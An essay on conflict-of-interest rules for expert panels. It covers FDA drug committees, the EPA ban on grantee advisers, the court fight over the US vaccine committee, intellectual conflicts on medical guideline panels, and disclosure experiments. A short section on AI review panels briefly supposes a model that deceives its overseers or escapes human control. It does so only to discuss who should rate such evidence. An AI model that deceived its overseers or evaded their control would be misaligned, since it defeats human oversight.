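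In the paper's most quoted result, the average expertise of committee members fell sharply after the 2007 law took effect, and members voted for approval more often. The rise in approval votes was the opposite of what the law's supporters wanted. Cooper and Golec suggest that committees with less expertise tend to vote in unexpected ways. In a 2015 report for the same institute, they had warned that less expert members might misread the data and recommend unsafe or ineffective drugs.

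The fall in expertise is easier to attribute to the law than the rise in yes votes. Lurie's and Ackerley's teams found that members with ties were slightly more favourable to drugs than their colleagues, so removing them should have reduced yes votes a little. The law could have increased yes votes only if the replacements were more favourable than the members they replaced. That is possible, but the mix of drugs before the committees may also have changed after 2007, and comparing votes before and after the law cannot by itself separate the two explanations.

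The 2015 report argued that conflicted members also judge better, because they were around 40% less likely than other members to disagree with the FDA's final decision when it approved a drug. This is a poor test of judgement, because a member who always votes yes never disagrees with an approval. The FDA also hears the committee's advice before deciding, so its decisions are not independent of the votes. Gaffney suggests a drug's later record on the market as a better standard, since some approved drugs turn out to be unsafe.

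Golec and Cooper had an indirect tie to the drug industry themselves. Zuckerman notes in *FDA Panels* that the money for the institute came from the late Daniel Searle, a former chief executive of the drug company G.D. Searle. In 2013 the institute's board of overseers included lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline. This is a conflict of interest, and Golec and Cooper's policy conclusion suits the industry. However, their basic finding, that conflicted and unconflicted members vote much alike, is close to that of Lurie's team, which argued the opposite side.

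### How far to trust a measure of expertise

The published summary of the 2019 paper calls the fall in expertise "sharp" but doesn't give its size or define expertise. The 2013 data included degrees and fields as possible measures of expertise. Other studies, including *Experts and Financial Ties*, also count scientific contributions such as publications.

Scores of this kind do capture something useful. Italy assigns academics at random to the committees that decide promotions, and *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees* (Makany and Zinovyeva, 2026) uses this to compare committees whose members had stronger and weaker publication records. Committees with better-published members chose candidates whose work later received more citations and who advanced faster. The presence of better-published members also made their fellow committee members work harder. If FDA committees are similar,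 losing one leading scientist could weaken the whole group.

Even so, a score based on publications would exaggerate what the FDA lost. A survey cited in the 2013 report found that medical academics with industry relationships published more leading articles, and about 60% of those surveyed said that industry involvement had contributed to their most important work. Some of those articles may exist because a company paid for the research, in which case a panel that excludes people with such ties will score lower even if its members are just as good at spotting a flawed trial. Publications also measure skill at producing research, and a statistician with few famous papers may be the most useful member of a panel.

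In written comments collected for *Conflicted scientists* (McComas, 2005), many FDA advisers were more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by colleagues with minor conflicts of interest. Advisers have an interest in defending committees like their own, but they have also seen both kinds of colleague at work.

The cap's benefits are harder to quantify. Gentilini and colleagues report that several studies found fewer conflicts among members after 2007, with no similar fall among public speakers. The cap may also have kept out some members with exclusive ties to a sponsor, which would be a benefit, but neither the 2013 report nor the 2019 paper covers that group separately. A rule aimed only at exclusive ties would have excluded far fewer people from the committees.

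### The EPA bars its own grant holders

Scott Pruitt, who ran the EPA in 2017, was worried about advisers receiving money from the agency itself. The EPA's advisory committees review the science behind its rules, and many of their members also ran research projects that it funded. In October 2017 Pruitt issued a directive that barred anyone with an EPA grant from serving on the committees, and promised that advisers would be "financially independent from the agency". According to DTN's *EPA Science Board Directive Defeated* (2020), the agency had calculated that members of three committees received up to $77 million in grants over three years while they served.

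The argument deserves a serious answer because a scientist whose laboratory depends on an agency's grants has a financial tie to a party that wants its advisers to endorse its work. If a company's grant creates a conflict when a scientist reviews that company's product, it is hard to see why an agency's grant creates none when the scientist reviews that agency's rule. At $77 million, the ties were also substantial, although the amount does not show that they changed anyone's advice.

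Pruitt's other aim fits the financial argument less well. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Rejects Trump Reforms of EPA Science Advisory Committees*, by a law professor, describes the directive as an attempt to remove what Pruitt and others saw as a bias in favour of regulation. But a scientist who wants to please a funder will favour what the funder favours, and in 2017 the EPA's leaders wanted less regulation. Grants could still create a bias towards regulation if the career staff who award them prefer it whoever is in charge. Otherwise, any such bias more likely comes from selection, because people who study pollution for a living may already worry about it.

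The directive quickly changed the panels' membership. Academics made up 77% of the EPA's science advisers in January 2017 and 55% by March 2018, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump’s EPA Skipped Ethics Reviews for Several New Advisers, Government Watchdog Finds*. Scientist membership fell by 27% on the Science Advisory Board and 45% on the Board of Scientific Counselors, according to a 2019 GAO report cited by Courthouse News. Many of the replacements worked for regulated industries or had links to them, according to Emmett Environmental Law & Policy Clinic's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020). The clinic has a stake in the dispute, having filed briefs against the EPA.

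When the EPA introduced a strict rule on one kind of tie, it also examined some new advisers less closely than its own process required. Its expert staff are supposed to record why each candidate would suit a committee, so that others can check the candidates' qualifications and the committee's balance. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, summarising GAO's findings, reports that the agency followed its process for most of its 22 committees but not all. GAO also found that several new advisers had not gone through ethics reviews.

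### The balance requirement and the courts

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs about a thousand panels that advise the US government, including all three discussed here. It requires each committee to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work it has to do. It also calls for safeguards against inappropriate influence on the committee's advice by special interests or by the authority that appoints the members.

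This rule requires balance, so a panel with no conflicted members can fail it and a panel with several can pass. The Act sets no quotas and does not list the viewpoints that count. A committee on air pollution presumably needs toxicologists who disagree about the evidence more than it needs members representing every public opinion. Because the wording is loose, judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce the rule.

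Opponents of the EPA's directive filed three lawsuits, two of which led to decisive rulings in 2020. In February a federal court in New York held that the agency had not explained why it needed a total ban when it already reviewed each adviser's conflicts. *Three Strikes and the EPA's Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*, in the National Law Review, reports that the same court struck the policy down on 15 April and called the agency's failings "serious". Six days later, according to King (2020) in *D.C. Circuit hands down 'resounding win for science'*, a federal appeals court in Washington unanimously held that judges could review the directive, and ruled against the EPA.

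The New York ruling faulted the EPA for giving no adequate reason for changing its policy. It did not establish that agency grants are harmless, and a better-argued ban might survive. In June, Reilly (2020) reported in *EPA gives up on barring grantees from science advisory panels* that the agency would not appeal and that the policy was dead "for now".

The unlawful rule had shaped the EPA's committees for more than two years, and the scientists who had lost their seats did not get them back when it ended. The EPA said in its statement on the decision that dropping the appeal did not affect who currently sat on the committees, and the New York court had not required it to reopen any of them.

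### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends which vaccines Americans should receive and when. Federal law ties insurance coverage to its recommendations, so its votes have more direct effects than those of an FDA drug committee. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, removed all 17 members in a single day. The reason given, as quoted by the medical news outlet AJMC (2026), was that the committee had been "plagued with persistent conflicts of interest" and had approved any vaccine put before it.

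The published evidence does not support this description of the committee in 2025. AJMC cites peer-reviewed research finding that reported conflicts on ACIP and the FDA's vaccine committee had declined steadily over 25 years and reached historic lows through 2024. The research relies on what members reported, so it would miss hidden ties. It also implies that conflicts were once considerably more common, which gives anyone who distrusts recommendations from that period a reason to re-examine them. But the remedy for a tainted past decision is to review it, since dismissing the current members does not correct it.

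Kennedy also charged that the committee was a rubber stamp. A high approval rate alone cannot show whether the members were biased or weak vaccines rarely reached a vote. Telling these apart would require the kind of comparison that researchers have made for FDA drug committees.

A broader defence of the dismissals is that trust had fallen so far that only a new committee could restore it. Elected governments are entitled to choose their advisers, and a secretary who believes that a committee has stopped questioning what it hears could reasonably want new people. This argument does not depend on any member having a financial tie. But a new panel can restore trust only if people other than the secretary's supporters find it credible, so the choice of replacements is crucial.

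The new members of the US vaccine committee included some vocal vaccine sceptics, according to Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee and Changes to Childhood* (2026), and the new committee voted to change the long-standing recommendation that all babies receive a hepatitis B vaccine at birth. Four medical groups sued in Boston on 7 July 2025, according to the History of Vaccines chronology, and others joined later. They argued that the charge of conflicts of interest was a pretext. Fierce Healthcare's *Judge allows providers' lawsuit against RFK Jr.'s ACIP changes to move forward* reports that they also complained that Kennedy had promised to release the new members' financial disclosures and ethics agreements but had not done so.

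On 16 March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy issued a preliminary ruling for the plaintiffs. His order suspended the appointments of 13 new members, every vote the new committee had taken, and the government's January overhaul of the childhood vaccine schedule, according to *Federal Court Blocks U.S. Vaccine Policy Overhaul* (2026) by AAI, an association of immunologists. Reason's *Federal Judge Blocks RFK Jr.'s Arbitrary Changes to Childhood Vaccine Policy* (2026) adds that Kennedy had made a total of 15 appointments, and that Murphy considered the vast majority of the appointees unqualified to judge the risks and benefits of vaccines.

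The ruling also drew on the Federal Advisory Committee Act. AzPHA's *Issues a Preliminary Injunction*, an account by Arizona's public health association, says that the court found strong evidence that the committee was improperly formed. The new members had not gone through the standard vetting, and some had publicly argued against vaccines. The Act's balance requirement applies to the range of views on the whole committee, whether or not any member's views count as a conflict, so one sceptic on a panel of 17 would not violate it and might improve the discussion.

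The government appealed in April. In June, Woodward and Zorn (2026) wrote for the government in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* that one district judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". The appeals court heard the case on 6 October. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports the government's argument that the committee could not meet because the court might block any new appointments too. The judges seemed to have doubts about the order, and Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that one of them could not tell what legal authority it rested on.

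The government has a point that a country that needs vaccine advice is worse off with no working committee, and that if judges can suspend appointments because a panel looks unbalanced, every future secretary will face similar lawsuits. But much of the problem comes from the decision to remove everyone at once. If Kennedy had replaced members as their terms ended, or removed only those with a documented conflict, the committee would still have had experienced members to continue its work.

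### How the choice of tie shapes a panel

A conflict-of-interest rule can change a panel's verdict by changing who can serve on it. Suppose 20 people are qualified to advise on a pollution limit. Eight hold agency grants, six have industry ties and six have neither. Six of the grant holders favour a stricter limit, as do two of those with industry ties and three of the rest, for a total of 11 of 20, or 55%. If officials bar the grant holders, support falls to five of 12, or 42%. If they bar people with industry ties instead, it rises to nine of 14, or 64%. Barring both groups leaves six people, who are evenly split and may be too few to fill a panel.

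A rule that excludes experts with one kind of tie but admits those with the opposing kind can sound principled, and officials could apply it consistently, but it still skews the panel. This is true whether the ties influenced the experts or the experts held their views first. An official who knows roughly how each group thinks can therefore choose the verdict by choosing which tie disqualifies. An honest official who worries about only one kind of money will have the same effect by accident. A panel on AI risk would be skewed in the same way if its organisers barred people with ties to developers and admitted people with ties to campaign groups, or the other way round.

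The FDA's cap was less open to this problem than the EPA's directive, because it covered ties to competitors as well as to the sponsor. But it still missed some biases, since representatives active in an advocacy group can strongly favor one side without having a financial interest that needs a waiver. Kanter and Mankowitz found that 59% of patient representatives and 49% of consumer representatives had a role in such a group. More than half of those patient representatives, and nearly three-quarters of those consumer representatives, were founders, board members or executives. It would be odd to exclude them all, since the FDA appoints them to speak for patients and consumers, but the committee needs enough other members to balance them.

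The decisions were also made differently. Congress debated the FDA's cap, passed it as a law that treated every drug company alike, and repealed it when its drawbacks became clear. Pruitt and Kennedy each acted alone and controlled who would fill the vacancies. In 2020, the EPA concluded that any future blanket ban on grant holders should be an ethics regulation. This would need the agreement of the Office of Government Ethics, so the official who appoints the panel could no longer decide alone which ties disqualify someone.

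## Intellectual conflicts on medical guideline panels

A clinical practice guideline tells doctors which tests and treatments to offer. A panel writes it by reviewing the published studies and judging whether the benefits outweigh the harms. The specialists on the panel often ran some of those studies, so they have a stake in the panel's conclusions even if no company has ever paid them. Medical societies have been trying to define, count and restrict such intellectual conflicts for more than 15 years, and their experience is the best available evidence on whether this can be done.

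### Counting the conflicts

*Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines* (Brems, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) examined 39 guidelines that heart and lung societies published in 2018 and 2019. It searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for work by each of the 737 guideline authors. It counted an author as having a conflict if they had written a study that the guideline reviewed, an editorial that took a clear side on one of its recommendations, or an earlier guideline on the subject. By this measure, 64% of the authors had an intellectual conflict, within the range of 40% to 80% that other studies report for financial conflicts. At least one chair or co-chair had an intellectual conflict in 34 of the 36 guidelines that named any. The rate was 71% among specialists in the field but only 14% among methodologists, experts in weighing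 evidence.

Conflicts of this kind are therefore fairly easy to measure. Two reviewers who searched for editorials and earlier guidelines agreed 85% of the time, and authorship of a study is even easier to check. Brems and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much these conflicts bias recommendations. In the median guideline, 20% of the authors had written an editorial agreeing with a recommendation, while the median for editorials disagreeing was zero. The authors may have written their own opinions into the guidelines, the societies may have picked like-minded people, or most experts may have agreed with the recommendations anyway.

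An intellectual conflict can do harm even if it biases nobody. A major American society of family doctors refused to endorse the 2017 high blood pressure guideline from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology (AHA/ACC), largely because of its authors' intellectual conflicts. If the advice was sound, some patients missed its benefits because their doctors' society did not trust it.

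### Who recommends mammograms

Breast cancer screening with X-rays saves some lives. It also finds cancers that would never have caused symptoms (overdiagnosis), which leads to needless treatment. Experts have disagreed for decades about whether the benefit outweighs the harm, especially for women in their forties.

*Author's specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines* (Norris, Burda et al., 2012) compared 12 breast cancer screening guidelines for women aged 40 to 49 at average risk. All five panels that included a radiologist recommended routine screening, as did three of the seven panels without one. Primary care physicians made up 38% of authors on guidelines that recommended routine screening and 90% on those that did not. Guidelines were also more likely to recommend routine screening when the lead author had recently published more on diagnosing and treating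 breast disease. This result comes closest to an intellectual conflict in the sense used here, but an author who publishes more on the disease may also know more about it.

Reviews of the research show a similar pattern. Raichand, Dunn and colleagues (2017), in *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening*, classified 59 conclusions from 50 reviews as favourable to screening or not. Clinicians reached favourable conclusions 63% of the time (12 of 19), compared with 32% (13 of 40) for other authors, who were mostly from public health and statistics. The type of evidence a review included did not clearly explain the difference. But favourable conclusions were also more common among authors who declared a financial interest (six of eight) than among those who declared none (10 of 32).

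Jørgensen, Klahn and Gøtzsche (2007), in *Are benefits and harms in mammography screening given equal attention*, examined how 143 articles from 2004 described the harms of screening. Fifteen articles with an author who worked in a screening programme mentioned overdiagnosis, and six of them played it down or rejected it. Only one of the 14 by authors with no link to screening did so. Gøtzsche also had a stake in the question, having worked on a review that questioned the value of screening, and declared this as a competing interest. To limit its influence, Gøtzsche judged the articles with the names and affiliations removed. The trends were weaker in this blinded analysis than in the other two investigators' unblinded one, but the difference on overdiagnosis remained.

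These studies show fairly consistently that specialists in screening have a higher opinion of it than other doctors do, but they cannot show why. Radiologists have training and experience that other doctors lack, probably chose the field partly because they believed in it, and often earn a salary from screening. Any of these could explain their enthusiasm.

The peer review study *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?* comes closer to isolating a scientist's stake in their own work. Reviewers who cited their own papers in a review had 0.57 times the odds of approving the first version of an article outright (99.4% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.73). For revised versions, the odds ratio was 0.15 (0.08 to 0.30). These reviewers were about as likely as others to reject an article completely, so they seem mainly to have held back full approval. That would fit reviewers withholding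 approval until the authors cite them, and reviewers whose work the authors had cited were more likely to approve revised versions. However, a reviewer who has written a lot on the subject may also find more to object to.

### What the Cochrane review found

*Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* is a review by Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. It combines 21 studies, including several of the FDA voting studies, on whether conflicts of interest are associated with favourable recommendations. In the table, a risk ratio above 1 means that recommendations in favour of the drug, device or screening were more common in documents with the conflict. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

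| Conflict and type of document | Documents | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 (0.93 to 1.69) |
| Financial, advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 (0.99 to 1.45) |
| Financial, opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 (0.91 to 7.55) |
| Financial, narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 (0.97 to 1.49) |
| Financial, all four types | 1,456 | 1.26 (1.09 to 1.44) |
| Radiologist on the panel, mammography guidelines | 12 | 2.10 (0.92 to 4.77) |

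Even for financial conflicts, the evidence is weaker than people often assume. The result is clear only when the four types of document are combined, which the reviewers decided to do after planning the study. In *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, the journal version of the review, Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) judged that 15 of the 21 studies had not dealt adequately with confounding, because they compared documents about different drugs or different patients. The ratio is largest for opinion pieces, and the reviewers suggest in the same paper that this is because opinion writers have more room for interpretation.

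Only the last row covers non-financial conflicts, and it reuses the 12 mammography guidelines. Its ratio is higher than the one for financial conflicts in guidelines, but the interval runs from a slight negative effect to almost a fivefold increase. The result is therefore not evidence either that intellectual conflicts matter more than financial ones or that they do not matter.

Bero, who argues against the term "non-financial conflict", co-wrote both the review and the mammography study it includes. This would be an intellectual conflict by Brems and colleagues' criteria. The team handled it by keeping Bero out of selecting the studies, extracting their data and rating their quality.

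### The chest physicians' experiment

The American College of Chest Physicians went further than most societies by giving intellectual and financial conflicts equal weight in the ninth edition of its guideline on drugs that prevent blood clots, published in 2012. The policy's designers, quoted by Brems and colleagues, defined an intellectual conflict as academic activity that creates "the potential for an attachment to a specific point of view" and could unduly affect someone's judgement of a specific recommendation. Having written a study under review counted as an important intellectual conflict. Panellists with a primary conflict could not vote on the recommendation it concerned, and Akl, El-Hachem and colleagues say in *Considering intellectual, in addition to financial, conflicts of interest proved important* that the policy also restricted discussion. Panellists with only a secondary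 conflict faced no restrictions.

The College also put methodologists in charge. Akl, Karl and Guyatt explain in *Giving a prominent role to methodologists with GRADE expertise* that a methodologist edited each of the 15 chapters, with the leading specialist as deputy. GRADE is a standard system for rating evidence and turning it into recommendations. *Exploring the experiences with a new policy for managing conflict of interest* reports that, before the policy took effect, both methodologists and specialists were uneasy about their roles and the two groups disagreed about how the policy would affect the guideline's quality.

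The 102 panellists made 4,030 disclosures about 431 recommendations. For the median recommendation, nobody had a primary conflict of either kind, though as many as seven panellists had a primary intellectual conflict on a single recommendation. On 63 recommendations, or 15%, at least one panellist had a primary intellectual conflict and nobody had a primary financial one. A policy that covered only financial conflicts would have restricted nobody on those 63. The study did not measure whether recommendations were biased, although Brems and colleagues cite the 15% to suggest how many could be.

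The voting rule mostly failed to keep conflicted panellists from voting. The final conference voted on nine controversial recommendations out of 628. *Low anonymous voting compliance with the novel policy* (Neumann, Akl and colleagues, 2013) used a survey and the public declarations to work out who should have abstained. All 14 conflicted panellists abstained in one vote, but in seven others compliance ranged from one panellist in 19 to one in three. Assuming the worst case, that every ineligible vote had gone to the winning side, the paper found that the breaches might have affected two recommendations. Because the votes were anonymous, nobody could catch the panellists who broke the rule. Some may have ignored it, and others may have lost track of which of the 4,030 disclosures barred them from which votes.

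Even so, the new approach probably made a difference. *Guideline conflict of interest management and methodology* (Agoritsas, Neumann and colleagues, 2017) compared two editions of the guideline and concluded that conflict management and methodology heavily affected the strength of its recommendations. Since so few conflicted panellists abstained, I think the methodologists who ran the chapters are a more likely cause than the voting rule. Something similar seems to have happened with cancer screening. *Cancer screening recommendations*, an international comparison, reports that the American urologists' association became more conservative after it moved from expert consensus to an evidence-based process.

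An expert kept off one panel can also still influence another. The first author of the eighth edition's chapter on preventing clots had consulted for several makers of blood thinners, and the College restricted this expert's role in the ninth edition because of financial and intellectual conflicts. *Venous thromboembolism prophylaxis may cause more harm than benefit*, a critical analysis of the guidelines, reports that a Canadian guide to preventing clots came out three months after the ninth edition, with the same expert as first author and partial funding from Pfizer, one of the companies the expert had consulted for.

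### The heart associations' current rules

The AHA and ACC approved their current rules in August 2025. Their *Relationships with Industry and Other Entities* (2025) avoids the term "conflict of interest" because "the intent is not to imply conflict or bias". Candidates must report all their relationships, and staff decide which are relevant. A tie is relevant if the company makes a product that the guideline discusses or a competing product, or if the panellist or someone in their household could reasonably expect to gain or lose from the guideline's content. It seems sensible to treat ties to the maker and ties to a competitor alike, without guessing the direction of the bias, because FDA committee members with competitor ties did not vote against the drug as their financial interest would suggest.

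A panellist with a relevant tie may discuss every topic but may not vote on the recommendations the tie concerns. For example, a cardiologist who consults for the maker of one blood thinner could discuss a rival drug but could not vote on recommendations about either drug. The same cardiologist could draft and vote on a section about exercise if the company sold nothing related to it.

There are also limits on the panel as a whole:

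- At least 51% of the members, counting the chair, must have no relevant tie.
- The chair may have a relevant tie but not a significant one, which means at least 5% of a company, at least $5,000 of its stock, or payments above 5% of the chair's income.
- Employees and directors of companies in the industry cannot serve.
- Payments of $10,000 or less in total from all relevant companies do not count.

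These limits apply from six months before the first meeting until publication. That window is short, so someone who stopped consulting seven months before the first meeting counts as free of ties. Selling publicly traded shares immediately ends the tie they created. Federal research grants should be reported but generally do not count as relevant. Pruitt took the opposite approach at the EPA.

The associations have a better way of enforcing recusal than the chest physicians had. Panellists vote confidentially but in writing, and the chair and a staff adviser check that everyone with a relevant tie abstained. The published guideline lists the recusals. Staff also search a federal database of company payments to doctors for ties that panellists failed to report. A conflicted panellist could still persuade the others before the vote. The chair can ask anyone who exerts undue influence to leave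 the discussion, whether or not they have a tie, but may hesitate to ask a respected colleague.

The rules were once stricter for some subjects. ACC/AHA (2019) barred anyone with a relevant tie from writing the guidelines on preventing heart disease, including those on blood pressure and obesity, because these guidelines affected so many people. The 2025 procedures use one set of limits for all guidelines.

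A limit on the share of panel members with conflicts also does little if nobody enforces it. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* found 41 organisations that said most members of their panels must be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 had published a guideline in which most members disclosed financial ties to biomedical companies. Some of those ties may have been too small or too old to count under the organisations' rules, but probably not all of them were.

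The AHA and ACC manage intellectual conflicts mainly by trying to include "a broad range of intellectual positions" on each panel. Their detailed voting rules cover products, not a panellist's own research. In Brems and colleagues' sample, none of the 14 cardiology guidelines came from an organisation with a policy on intellectual conflicts, compared with 72% of the lung guidelines. Nobody in the sample, in either specialty, recused themselves because of an intellectual conflict.

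### The case for a narrower term

Bero and Grundy would not call most of these things conflicts. Their list of mere interests includes having been an investigator on a study under review and having published a commentary on the topic. These are close to two of the three things Brems and colleagues count as conflicts. They argue that everyone on a panel has beliefs and training, so excluding some people for theirs only makes the rest look neutral. They cite an analysis of advisers the FDA had recused for intellectual conflicts. Each recusal was followed by a decision that favoured industry, and the agency had never excluded anyone for supporting a product. A rule that removes only sceptics is plainly skewed, although the analysis does not prove that the missing experts would have changed the results.

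Bero and Grundy propose asking prospective panellists for a short account of their background, their views and why they want to serve, rather than requiring recusal. The organisers would use these accounts to find contrasting opinions, and would later publish a summary of how the panel's make-up influenced its decisions. Bero and Grundy are stricter than the AHA and ACC about money, and would keep financially conflicted members out of the discussion as well as the decision.

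Brems and colleagues agree that "non-financial conflict" is too broad a term. The articles reviewed in *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* apply it to religious views, political affiliations and personal rivalries, among other things, and no panel could manage all of those. But Brems and colleagues argue that "intellectual conflict" can be a narrow term with criteria that anyone can check. A panellist whose study the guideline endorses may gain in reputation and career, so their stake in the study is more than a belief. *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* attributes another approach to Rodwin, which is to ask whether a person has an incentive or a conflicting loyalty. A loyalty can be to a viewpoint as well as to an employer.

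Authorship is closer to a conflict of interest than Bero and Grundy allow, even by their own tests of whether a person can shed the interest, whether it pushes in a consistent direction and how far its influence spreads. Researchers can't undo a publication, but a panel can easily have someone else assess the study, and Bero and Grundy accept this kind of rearrangement as a remedy when spouses work in the same laboratory. The direction is also predictable, because a scientist who has published a finding has an obvious reason to defend it. Authorship fits the third test less well, since few researchers have a sponsor's reach.

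Beliefs do much worse on the same tests, so it makes sense to balance opinions on a panel but recuse panellists only from judging their own work. *Diagnosis and Management of Infectious Encephalitis in Adults*, a European guideline on brain inflammation, shows how narrow a recusal can be. Nobody extracted data from their own study or rated its quality, but the organisers saw no need to stop anyone from voting. The panel lost almost no expertise this way. But an author who cares about a whole theory, and not just one study, can still defend it in every other part of the work.

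### Published views on AI risk

Panels that evaluate AI can apply the same distinction. Suppose a panel must decide whether a new model is likely to deceive the people overseeing it, and the evidence includes an experiment in which an earlier model did so. The researcher who ran the experiment has an intellectual conflict, because dismissing the experiment would damage their published work. So does a critic who has published a paper calling the result an artefact of a contrived scenario. Both could explain their positions to the panel, but neither should rate the experiment. An evaluator who designed a test would be in the same position if the panel had to decide whether that test was valid.

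General opinions are harder to classify. NICE, the British body that writes national guidelines, has a broader definition than the chest physicians did. *Managing Conflicts of Interest* quotes its definition of personal non-financial interests, which includes a clear opinion reached through research, a public statement that people could reasonably see as prejudicial to an objective reading of the evidence, and holding office in an advocacy group with a direct interest in the matter. One researcher may have written that AI will probably escape human control, and another that this is science fiction. Both statements would matter if the panel had to judge whether a model could escape control, but much less if it had to judge whether the model could help someone write malicious software, because neither answer to that question would count against either prediction.

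The threshold should not depend on which side a reviewer takes. An organiser can test this by imagining the same statement with the opposite conclusion. If signing an open letter for a pause in AI development disqualifies a reviewer, then signing one against a pause should as well. Like radiologists, researchers who study how AI might go wrong have a professional stake, because their field would shrink if people stopped worrying about those risks. Engineers who build AI products have one too, because a harsh verdict would hurt their work. Excluding either profession would remove much of the relevant knowledge, so a balanced panel is better.

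A rule that excluded everyone with a relevant publication would be unworkable. If 64% of guideline authors in two large medical specialties have an intellectual conflict, the share among AI evaluators is unlikely to be small. But the chest physicians' disclosures suggest that conflicts are less common on any single question, since the median recommendation had no panellist with a primary conflict. Organisers of an AI model review could likewise consider separately what the model can do, whether it would misbehave and how well the safeguards work, and recuse people only from questions that involve their own research. With two or three reviewers, though, even one recusal could leave nobody qualified to answer a question.

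Putting methodologists in charge seems to have worked better for the chest physicians than the voting ban did, but it would be harder in AI. The physicians had GRADE and many clinical trials to apply it to, whereas AI evaluators still lack settled methods for some of the risks they assess. A statistician or an auditor from another field could still lead a review and would have no published theory of AI risk to defend, but would have to rely more on the judgement of the panel's AI experts.

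## Experiments on what disclosure does

Nearly every policy on conflicts of interest requires disclosure, and some require nothing else. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, call disclosure the one constant across policies that otherwise differ widely. The FDA and the medical societies combine it with recusal, so their records cannot show what disclosure does alone. Experiments can isolate its effect because the experimenter decides which listeners learn about a conflict.

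### Guessing the money in a jar

The best-known experiment is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), and Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same name describes it in full. The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and made each one either an adviser or an estimator. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, which held between $10.01 and $27.06. They saw each jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, and the experimenter shuffled the suggestions and handed them to the estimators.

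An estimator earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value and 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error, with nothing for a guess more than $5 off. One group of advisers was paid on the same scale, so they earned the most when their estimator was accurate. The other advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more the further their estimator guessed above the true value. They received $1 for an overestimate of between 50 cents and $1, and $5.50 for one of more than $5.

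Some estimators with conflicted advisers saw a note in large bold type under the advice, saying that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimate was. The rest learned nothing about the adviser's pay. All advisers also recorded a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate, so the researchers could compare what advisers said with what they believed.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
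|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with an undisclosed conflict gave advice that averaged $3.32 above their private estimates. When the conflict was disclosed, their advice averaged $7.10 above. Estimators who saw the disclosure marked the advice down more, but they offset only about two-thirds of the extra exaggeration, because disclosure raised the advice by $4.00 and their guesses by $1.33. Their errors grew by 30% and they earned about a fifth less.

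The increases in exaggeration and in estimators' errors are statistically clear. The increases in guesses and in discounting could be due to chance, and the fall in earnings is borderline. People's tendency to undervalue the jars also complicates the results. The warned estimators' average guess of $18.14 almost matched the true average of $18.16, so their larger errors came from more widely scattered guesses, not from guessing too high overall.

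A second experiment in the dissertation, with 261 participants, avoided this problem by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which people judged more accurately. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and the advisers wrote out their disclosures by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average, while conflicted advisers suggested $236,138 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. This time, estimators who received a disclosure discounted the advice significantly more than those who did not, but they still earned over a third less.

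### Why advisers exaggerate and listeners correct too little

Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure affects advisers in two ways. The first is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The second is strategic, since an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice can inflate it beforehand to compensate. Both would produce the pattern in the jar experiment, and Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) ran further studies to examine them in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

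Listeners find it hard to correct properly for an adviser's conflict of interest, because they need to know how much it tempts that particular adviser and how far the adviser resists. Most people also assume that conflicts work through deliberate dishonesty, so they underestimate how much an honest adviser can be biased without noticing. Even when listeners decide to ignore a number, it may still influence them, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

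In an unpublished experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer up or down, others that it was random, and others that its source might have wanted to sway them in either direction. Answers followed the suggestions, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

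The finding that disclosure biases advisers has replicated better than the finding that it harms listeners. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, the 2011 paper's entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt, published by Sah in 2019, and classes it as a success. Sah again found that disclosure made advice more biased, but found little or no sign that it made listeners guess higher, become less accurate or discount more, and reports that the 2011 paper had not found much sign of these effects either. More biased advice should hurt listeners if they discount it no more than before, so the harm may be real but too variable for samples of this size to detect.

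### The discomfort of saying no

Advice can also influence people who don't believe it. In the first experiment in Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's *The Burden of Disclosure*, 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh took part in pairs. One person in each pair chose between two dice lotteries after hearing the other's recommendation. Lottery A had better prizes, and 98% of people in an earlier test preferred it. Advisers with a conflict got their own roll of the dice only if the chooser picked lottery B.

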